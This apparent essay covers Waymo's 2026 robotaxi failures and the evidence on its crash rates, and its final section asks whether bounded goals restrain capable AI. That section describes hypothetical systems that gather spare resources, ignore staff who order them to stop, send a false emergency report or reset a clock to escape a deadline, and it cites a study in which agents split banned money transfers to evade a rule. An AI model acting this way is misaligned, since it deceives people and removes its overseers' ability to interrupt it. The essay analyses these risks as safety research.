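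The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding traffic back on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, Engadget reported in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

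On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. It had no final remedy yet and said the events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo had updated every driverless car by the end of June, so either the June repair was incomplete or the cars had another fault that it didn't address. For now, Waymo has again narrowed the operating domain, this time by excluding all freeways.

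### When the reason for stopping disappears from view

Waymo filed another recall the same day, over a car that stopped correctly and then moved too soon. On 8 May, one of the police officers directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies.

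The officer's instruction still applied, but the software seems to have followed it only while the officer was visible. Uber's software made a related error in Tempe when it discarded Herzberg's past positions. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. A car that loses sight of an officer can't wait forever, because the officer may have left, but Waymo has not said publicly how long its cars now wait.

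### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

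The cars also sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. In December, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose, for illustration, that cars send ten requests a minute and staff can answer eight. The queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each stuck car also makes the junction harder for the next car to navigate, which may lead to more requests. On an ordinary day, a small staff can serve a large fleet because cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes many cars need help at once.

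Waymo executives told a hearing at City Hall in March 2026 that the volume had overwhelmed the system. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, and that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from the company. Both problems would leave a car waiting for an answer. There was fewer than one reported stop for every 100 of the 7,000 signals, but a car stuck in a junction can hold up everyone who needs to cross it. The true number of stops may be higher. A lawyer for Waymo told a state hearing in January that the number of cars stalled by these delays was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

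Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the fleet to give each car information about regional power cuts, so that it could cross dark junctions "more decisively". With that information, a car can link a dark signal to the power cut and has less need to request a check from staff. But if the checks had been catching real mistakes, reducing them will let some of those mistakes through. Waymo hasn't published how often staff told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone.

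### What the city objected to

At 5:46 pm on the day of the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire on Grant Avenue. Over three hours he sent five messages about blocked streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said stalled Waymos had also hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation.

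Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that one of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold to Waymo. Police had helped clear the company's cars from at least four junctions. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes her as saying that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo apologised for the communication failures and said it had helped train 1,000 of the city's emergency workers. Mahmood replied that this amounted to training them to do roadside assistance better.

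Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the regulators instead. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that the rules required one. That requirement might explain why some cars stopped after losing their signal, but not the backlog, which came from checks that Waymo says it set up itself.

According to a legal analysis published by Stanford CIS, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. The flood formula also treats each car separately when S is a fixed number. The first car to stop at a junction may delay a few drivers, but the tenth may block the last way through for an ambulance. If each car counts only the delay it would cause on an empty street, all ten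 will stop too readily.

This problem also arises outside ordinary congestion. On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance driver had to reverse and find another route. In April, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). After Waymos added to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, Lurie asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars should behave during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

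Engineers can't make stopping the safe default everywhere, because a stopped car can keep help from reaching someone. But if they penalize stopping heavily, the car may drive into a flood or a closed lane. Even pulling off the road can cause harm, as it did with a Cruise car in San Francisco. A car that can't determine how to proceed has better options before a junction than in the middle of one, because it can wait there for an answer without blocking cross traffic.

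### The freezing robot problem

A car at a dark junction also has to judge whether other drivers will let it go. Robots that move through crowds face a similar difficulty, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, a cautious robot may calculate that every path forward is unsafe and stop, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed this problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

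Uncertainty is part of the cause. Suppose two people stand 3 metres apart, and the robot allows for each moving up to half a metre a second in any direction. The areas they might occupy meet after three seconds, so a robot that needs longer than that to pass between them finds no safe gap. With many people, these areas can cover all the space ahead. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

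More accurate predictions of each person's path don't fully solve the problem. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk if it stayed still would find no gap to pass through in a dense enough crowd. People get through because others slow a little or turn a shoulder for them, and the robot's predictions leave out that cooperation.

Joint prediction includes it by predicting the robot's path and everyone else's together. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes a planner that looks for the combination of paths with the highest value of

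P(f⁽ᴿ⁾, f | z₁:ₜ)

Here f⁽ᴿ⁾ is the robot's future path, f is the future paths of all the people, and z₁:ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to time t. The robot starts along its part of the best combination, observes how people respond and recalculates. The method in the 2017 paper estimates the probabilities from recordings of pedestrians, so that the robot moves more like a person.

A junction with one other driver shows how much this can matter. Suppose the car predicts that the other driver has a 40% chance of going first and a 60% chance of waiting. If it treats that prediction as fixed, moving off carries a 40% chance of conflict, so it waits, and it may face the same odds with the next driver. A joint model also takes into account that drivers seldom pull out in front of a car that is already moving. Suppose this makes the combination in which both go 100 times less likely than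 the separate predictions imply. If the car goes, the chance that the other driver goes too is then

(0.4 × 0.01) / (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6) ≈ 0.7%

The car can now edge forward and check whether the other driver is giving way. But the result depends heavily on how much cooperation is built into the model. If the combination is only ten times less likely, the risk is about 6%. If the model overstates people's willingness to yield, the car will push in front of them, contrary to Mobileye's rule that right of way is something others give.

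*Frozone* (2020) presents a method for steering a robot around areas where it would be likely to freeze and get in people's way. The paper reports less freezing than with earlier methods, but concludes that a robot can't avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

Joint prediction therefore helps with other road users who can respond to the car. It doesn't help with floodwater, and a car shouldn't enter a closed lane hoping the workers will move. It could also fail when robotaxis meet. A model trained on human drivers might predict that a Waymo stopped at a dark junction will soon move, when it is waiting for remote staff to answer. Sharing each car's status across the fleet would correct that prediction and help staff decide which car to move first.

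## What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's cars have driven into floodwater and past loading school buses, but they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's online safety data covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes the cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had.

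| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, with the human figure taken as exact. The number of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that row until it has the police report.

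The gap is widest for crashes that careful driving can prevent. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers, and 15 collisions with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93. The gap is narrowest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169, since a car has little control over the driver behind it. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern over 56.7 million miles, including a 96% reduction in junction injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87–99%).

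### Estimating what human drivers would have done

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100 miles.

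Next, they adjust for place, since busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (Waymo's share of miles in the area × human crash rate there)

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is the human average for that mix, which is 4.8.

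The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to match. It doesn't do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, rather than 82%, but the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 513. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury and called this unequivocal, but the figure depends heavily on a national estimate that may not fit these five cities.

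### Outside checks on Waymo's figures

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but replies that federal rules oblige it to report its crashes, that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by reading the companies' crash reports and removing those that a reasonable person wouldn't have taken to the police, instead of adding an estimate to the human total.

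That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60–75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though chance could explain that result. Three of the crashes involved cyclists, too few to support a useful conclusion about them.

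Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the small sample and the amount of data cleaning. The sample size is a weaker objection than it looks, because the confidence interval already accounts for there being only 64 crashes. The cleaning is a real limitation, because Teoh and colleagues had to judge each case from Waymo's own short and often redacted account, though they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They also relied on the company for its mileage.

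The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and is not corrected for unreported crashes. Across all cities, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 55% below Teoh and colleagues' uncorrected human rate of 1.49. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that few people would report.

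Insurance claims are another way to check Waymo's safety, because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the company's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

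### Roads, weather and empty cars

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, and it has tightened its weather limits since the San Antonio flood. But avoiding bad weather can't explain much of the difference in crash rates. Only 5% of the human crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data happened on wet roads, so removing all of them would lower the human rate by 5% at most. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars would do in a northern winter.

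A stronger objection is that Waymo's cars may drive on different kinds of roads than people do. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes were on non-freeway roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had no crashes. Nobody publishes the mileage needed to adjust for this. Waymo adjusts for location, but that helps only to the extent that its cars and human drivers use similar roads within each area. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles and have repeatedly entered closed lanes.

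About half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from all US operators and found that crashes involving driverless cars were less likely to injure someone than crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed is the same 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the benefit.

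Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or roughly six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were half as dangerous, the expected number would be three, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo accepts that it can't yet show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes alone. It instead cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

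Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that human drivers set too low a standard for safety. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating that average doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate.

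### No comparable figures for Tesla or Zoox

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes serious enough to report to the police between 2021 and 2024, but outsiders can't calculate its crash rate without its mileage. Tesla doesn't publish mileage for its Robotaxis either, so they can't be compared with Waymo's cars. Figures for Tesla's supervised software are no substitute, because they measure a car and a human driver together. The federal crash reports cover only US roads, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for Baidu's cars in China.

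Jang compares the mix of crash types rather than their frequency, so the method doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. But this comparison can't show how often the cars crash, because a company whose cars crashed ten times as often could have the same mix.

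One self-driving company's crash record is a poor guide to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, while Cruise had significantly more.

### A child hit near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The empty car turned left and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h), past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it.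 The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, drawing on video from the school and the car, says it was in the queue. Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, the Waymo stayed where it had stopped. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the Waymo to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the impact energy.

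Waymo's standard model of an attentive driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It keeps the speed and position that the Waymo had already chosen, and changes only how quickly the driver reacts and how they brake or swerve. It is a demanding test of reactions, since no real person is always that attentive. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², starting about a quarter of a second sooner accounts for the difference between hitting the girl at 14 mph and at 6 mph.

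The model can't test whether 17 mph was a sensible speed, because it gives the human driver the same speed. A small change would have mattered. Suppose the Waymo had begun braking at the same point, and just as hard, but from a lower speed v. It would have stopped before reaching the girl if

v² < 17² − 6² = 253, or v < 15.9 mph

A human with the model's slower reactions could also have stopped in time from about 10 mph, though this threshold is approximate because Waymo's speeds are rounded. Waymo's comparison therefore supports its claim about reactions, but it doesn't show that a careful driver would have hit the girl, because such a driver might have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

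Regulators are therefore asking about more than the braking. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car showed "appropriate caution" with children nearby at drop-off time, and whether it obeyed posted speed limits. The limit where it hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, which is possible, though the published speeds don't establish it. The car had just turned from a stop sign, and it could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within about 3 metres by accelerating gently.

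If Waymo's account is right, the car recognised the girl promptly, so the remaining question is whether it was given the right rules. A rule that only enforces the speed limit allows 25 mph beside a queue of cars dropping off children. Mobileye's fourth rule, to be careful where you can't see well, would require a lower speed if the designers assumed that a hidden child might run out. The NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause, and Waymo has not announced a change to how its cars set their speed near schools.

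### Why few crashes and repeated violations can both be true

Eleven days before that collision, a Waymo in Austin illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, but it didn't hit anyone. In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a child, though investigators have not established that the car broke a rule.

A crash rate measures harm across all of a fleet's driving, so a dangerous fault in a rare situation barely affects it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars illegally passed 50 school buses and that each pass had a 1-in-500 chance of injuring a child. The expected number of injuries would be 0.1, too small to notice among 183 injury crashes, even though each pass would be thousands of times riskier than an ordinary mile.

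New faults can also be hard to see in Waymo's overall injury rate because it combines the miles from all software releases. If one release doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes and raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. A low rate over several years is therefore weak evidence that a recent update is safe.

Waymo's crash figures miss some kinds of harm. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that blocked junctions and delayed ambulances rarely appear in the federal data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records don't count human-driven vehicles in such cases either. The comparison has no category for animals. In late 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco killed a cat called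 KitKat, which had been under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

A violation rate measures how often a car breaks a rule when that rule applies. Most violations hurt nobody, so the rate is a poor measure of a fleet's overall danger, but it can expose a fault before it causes an injury. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video". This is good advice for someone deciding whether a Waymo is safer than a taxi with a human driver, but the rate of illegal passes is more useful to a school district deciding whether to allow the cars near its buses. A low crash rate elsewhere doesn't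 justify leaving the fault that causes those passes unrepaired.

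## Whether a bounded goal keeps a capable system safe

Waymo's cars have broken traffic law, blocked an ambulance and driven into floodwater, but none pursued anything beyond its trip. None commandeered other vehicles to improve its chances of arriving, or evaded the staff who sent it back to its depot. Theorists worry about that kind of behaviour in far more capable systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, since these help with almost any project, an argument called instrumental convergence. Cars are a much more useful precedent for safer AI if their restraint comes from having a goal with an end point than if it has another cause.

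### Making drastic plans not worth pursuing

Finding a loophole in a bounded goal does not show that an AI would use it. Each constraint added to the goal may make the remaining disastrous plans harder to carry out, and the AI will ignore such a plan if doing the job normally scores better. People often overlook this when they argue about bounded goals. One person proposes a harmless-sounding goal, and another finds a disastrous way for a superintelligence to achieve it. The first adds a constraint, the second finds another loophole, and after a few rounds most people conclude that no wording is safe.

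Capping the goal has the largest effect. In the field's stock example, an AI makes paperclips. Suppose running its factory has a 99% chance of making a million of them, and seizing the world's resources has a one-in-a-billion chance of making 10³⁰. Without a cap, seizing resources would make 10²¹ paperclips on average, and running the factory only 990,000. If paperclips beyond the first million don't count, the average for seizing resources falls to 0.001, so the AI runs the factory.

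A time limit rules out slow plans. An AI that gets credit only for paperclips made in the next hour has no reason to build a factory that takes a week to finish, or to spend twenty years pretending to be harmless. A further rule could cancel all credit if the AI's actions kill anyone, even if they also save other people. Taking control of the world would already be hard, and this rule would make it much harder because the AI would have to avoid even one fatal accident.

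The limits also cover some of each other's gaps. An AI with a cap but no deadline might hide for years so that nobody could switch it off before it finished. An AI with a deadline but no rule about deaths might release a machine that kept doing damage after the deadline.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the kinds of work people want AI to do. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a task with limits on its scope, resources and time. He accepts Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and points out that a highly intelligent system can therefore have a small goal. For a small task, acquiring resources or ensuring survival would be wasted effort, which developers can train a system to avoid. For example, translation software benefits from knowing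 a lot about the world, but its only goal is to translate the sentence it is given. Drexler also mentions self-driving software, which drives "particular cars, usually on particular streets".

He doesn't think this makes every system safe. An AI with internet access and the goal of maximising the money in certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a fall in share prices. Organisations that use bounded services can also pursue resources without limit. Waymo, for example, keeps expanding to new cities, even though each car's task ends when it completes a trip.

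### Constraints that fail together

Adding constraints helps less if one trick defeats all of them. Suppose an AI has a 1-in-10 chance of evading each of five constraints. It evades all five once in 100,000 attempts if the chances are independent, but once in ten if the same trick works on every constraint. Mobileye's three sensing systems had the same weakness, since a vote among them adds little if they all fail in the same conditions. People are likely to leave the same gaps in all the constraints they invent, because they bring the same assumptions to each one.

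Designers have an advantage over someone defending a town against an unknown army, because they build the system they are trying to constrain. Some limits are also hard to evade by any method. A one-second deadline, for example, would rule out almost any plan to conquer a country. But a limit works only if it becomes part of what the system pursues. If the designers implement a deadline by reading a computer's clock, an AI that can change the clock can extend the deadline indefinitely.

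Tight limits also make a system less useful. An AI that considers only the next minute can't plan a railway, and one that accepts only small tasks can't solve a problem that nobody knows how to break into small tasks. Even a car benefits from looking further ahead. In San Antonio, a car that had spotted the flood several streets away could have driven round it. Developers who compete on usefulness therefore have a reason to loosen the limits.

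Loose limits may be enough to prevent some dangers. A cap of a trillion paperclips would cost a manufacturer nothing but remove almost all the incentive to turn a planet into paperclips. It would not prevent smaller harms, such as a factory poisoning a river to meet its quota.

### A car that must arrive by 3 pm

The calculation with the cap omitted a plan that makes the capped amount more certain. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, shows why this matters. It uses "task" to mean a bounded objective and takes its example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.

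A broomstick that maximises its expected score will flood the workshop, even though this goal looks like a task, with a small cauldron, a near deadline and no outcome that scores more than 1. Maximising the expected score means maximising the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability never quite reaches 1 because the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory wrong. Another bucket of water always raises the probability a little, so the broomstick keeps adding more.

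Bostrom made the same point about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI could keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to his book, notes that even a goal of ten paperclips would cause the problem.

A car can have this kind of goal too. Suppose it scores 1 for being at the address by 3 pm and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected score is its chance of arriving on time. The figures below are invented. The last column subtracts 0.005 for every hour the plan keeps a car busy.

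| Plan | Chance of arriving by 3 pm | Car-hours | Score after effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at 2:30 | 97% | 0.5 | 0.968 |
| Leave at 2:00 | 99% | 1 | 0.985 |
| Leave at noon | 99.9% | 3 | 0.984 |
| Leave at noon with 100 spare cars following | 99.999% | 303 | −0.515 |
| Leave at 2:00 and report a false gas leak to clear the road | 99.9% | 1 | 0.994 |

A car that maximises its chance of arriving would take the 100 spare cars. It would also have a reason to ignore remote staff who told it to pull over, because stopping would make it late. Even a goal that ends at 3 pm can therefore lead a capable system to gather resources and resist interruption until then.

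The deadline does end the effort, because nothing the car does after 3 pm can change whether it arrived on time, so checking again gains nothing. An AI told to make a million paperclips with no deadline never reaches that point, because it can always recount them and correct the total. "As soon as possible" has the same problem, since a mistake discovered next year would still be worth correcting.

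Repeated goals may also discourage excess, because resources used on one task are unavailable for the next. A robotaxi fleet that used 100 cars to make sure it completed one booking would miss the next 100 bookings. Similarly, people have other things to do, so they rarely check one thing forever.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley thinks the endless recounting is probably easy to prevent, either by rounding the estimated probability of success or by adding a small penalty for extra effort. The table suggests that the penalty works better. With rounding to the nearest per cent, the last three plans all have a 100% chance of success, so the car has no reason to prefer the spare cars or to avoid them. The penalty rules them out, but it then favours the false gas leak, because that plan uses only one car-hour and lying to the fire service carries no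 penalty.

### When 95% is good enough

Arbital suggests a different decision rule, satisficing. The broomstick accepts any plan that has at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron, and stops once it has carried the plan out. Under this rule, the car can leave at 2:30 and has no reason to look for a better plan. Wongpiromsarn's risk thresholds similarly let a car set out when it would otherwise stay parked because no trip is perfectly safe.

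The rule removes the pressure towards extreme effort but doesn't forbid such effort. All five plans in the table satisfy it, including the gas leak, so the car's behaviour depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. A planner that tries ordinary plans first will probably stop at one of them, but one that picks at random may choose an extreme one. Similarly, the broomstick may still flood the workshop, or do something terrible after 1 pm, when its goal no longer covers what happens.

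Satisficing is also least reassuring when the task is difficult. If heavy traffic cut the chances of all three ordinary plans to below 95%, only a drastic plan could still meet that threshold. The designers would need to add a rule allowing the car to fail and report that it will be late.

Even then, according to Arbital, the rule must hold throughout the system. A broomstick with a satisfactory plan for filling the cauldron could still contain a component that tries to improve its memory use as much as possible.

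### Objectives that leave some questions open

Eckersley's main argument is that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a fixed objective that ranks every outcome. It relies on impossibility theorems from ethics, which show that some sets of plausible principles can't all hold at once. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns how to compare populations. In simplified form, it starts with a small population of very happy people and applies four principles:

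1. Making them happier still, and adding many people whose lives are just worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. If enough people join, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even if its members are only slightly better off than the newcomers.
3. Making everyone in that equal population a little happier, and keeping it equal, is an improvement.
4. The original small population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

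The first three principles imply that the large population at the end is better than the small one at the start, but the fourth implies that it isn't. Any objective that ranks all these populations must therefore break at least one principle.

Eckersley proposes letting the system be uncertain. It could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, as in nuTonomy's rulebooks when two rules have no order between them. He proves that at least two of the principles in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it. The system could instead assign a probability to each comparison. In a cycle of n + 1 principles, at least one must then have a chance of violation of 1/(n + 1) or more, which is 25% for the four above.

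These theorems have little bearing on a car trip. Eckersley himself says that dilemmas about whom a car should hit receive too much attention, and that the real difficulties are recognising objects and predicting what will happen. He is concerned with systems that allocate medical care, assess prisoners or control weapons.

He adds two conjectures about power but proves neither. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended, so that more is always better, will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

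The first conjecture doesn't apply to a trip with an end point. The second would be very useful if it were true, but uncertainty doesn't always produce restraint. A car that doesn't know which of two airports its passenger wants still benefits from a full battery, which it needs for either trip. Similarly, an AI that is unsure of its final goal could seek resources useful for every candidate. The exception in the conjecture is also large, because people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly everything it might be trying to do.

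An uncertain system also needs something to do when it can't choose. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and he concedes that none is ideal. San Francisco's power cut showed how asking a person can fail when many cars do it at once.

### Limiting abilities instead of goals

A more recent proposal is to limit what a system can do. Developers would try to build an AI with enough ability in one field to be valuable but too little in others to cause a catastrophe, and would make sure that people could interrupt it in time. For instance, an AI that designs medicines needs to know chemistry but not politics or how to persuade people. This approach doesn't rely on having written the goal correctly.

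The proposal requires a gap between the abilities that make a system useful and those that make it dangerous, and in some fields that gap is small. A car that can drive through a city can also run someone over, so driving counts as a high-risk field under the proposal even though it is narrow. Researchers also don't know how far training can keep a system strong in one area and weak in the rest.

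What a model can do depends partly on the tools it has. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers tested two small language models on tasks that involved transferring money. Once the models had tools to act with, they sometimes split a prohibited transfer into several permitted ones to fulfill the user's request, although nobody had told them to evade the rule.

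### What holds a real car in check

Self-driving cars have several limits at once, and only one of them belongs to the goal.

| Limit on the car | What it prevents | A general language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motion plans that last seconds | Schemes that take hours to pay off | May work for hours or days |
| Few possible actions | False reports, purchases, hiring other vehicles | May have a browser, email and a command line |
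| A coded end to the trip | Endless checking that it has arrived | Often decides for itself whether it has finished |
| A restricted operating domain | Extending its own territory | May work in many fields |
| Owners who can change the whole fleet | A known fault continuing indefinitely | Developers can update a hosted model but can't recall downloaded copies |

Much of a self-driving car's safety comes from its small set of actions. It can steer, brake, accelerate, signal and ask its staff a question. It can't report a gas leak, so nobody has to write a rule against reporting one. The route planner plans much further ahead than the motion planner, but it chooses only among streets.

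The trip normally ends when the car's estimated position is close enough to the drop-off point. This is satisficing in practice, because ordinary code ends the trip without trying to make it more certain that the car has arrived. The code can't guarantee that the car will get there, as Johns found when his taxi kept circling the car park.

Owners can intervene because the cars don't plan ways to avoid intervention. Waymo took its whole fleet off freeways in November 2026, and no car could represent that decision as an obstacle to its trip, let alone prevent it. A system that understood its owners' plans and was maximising its chance of finishing its task could treat those plans as another obstacle.

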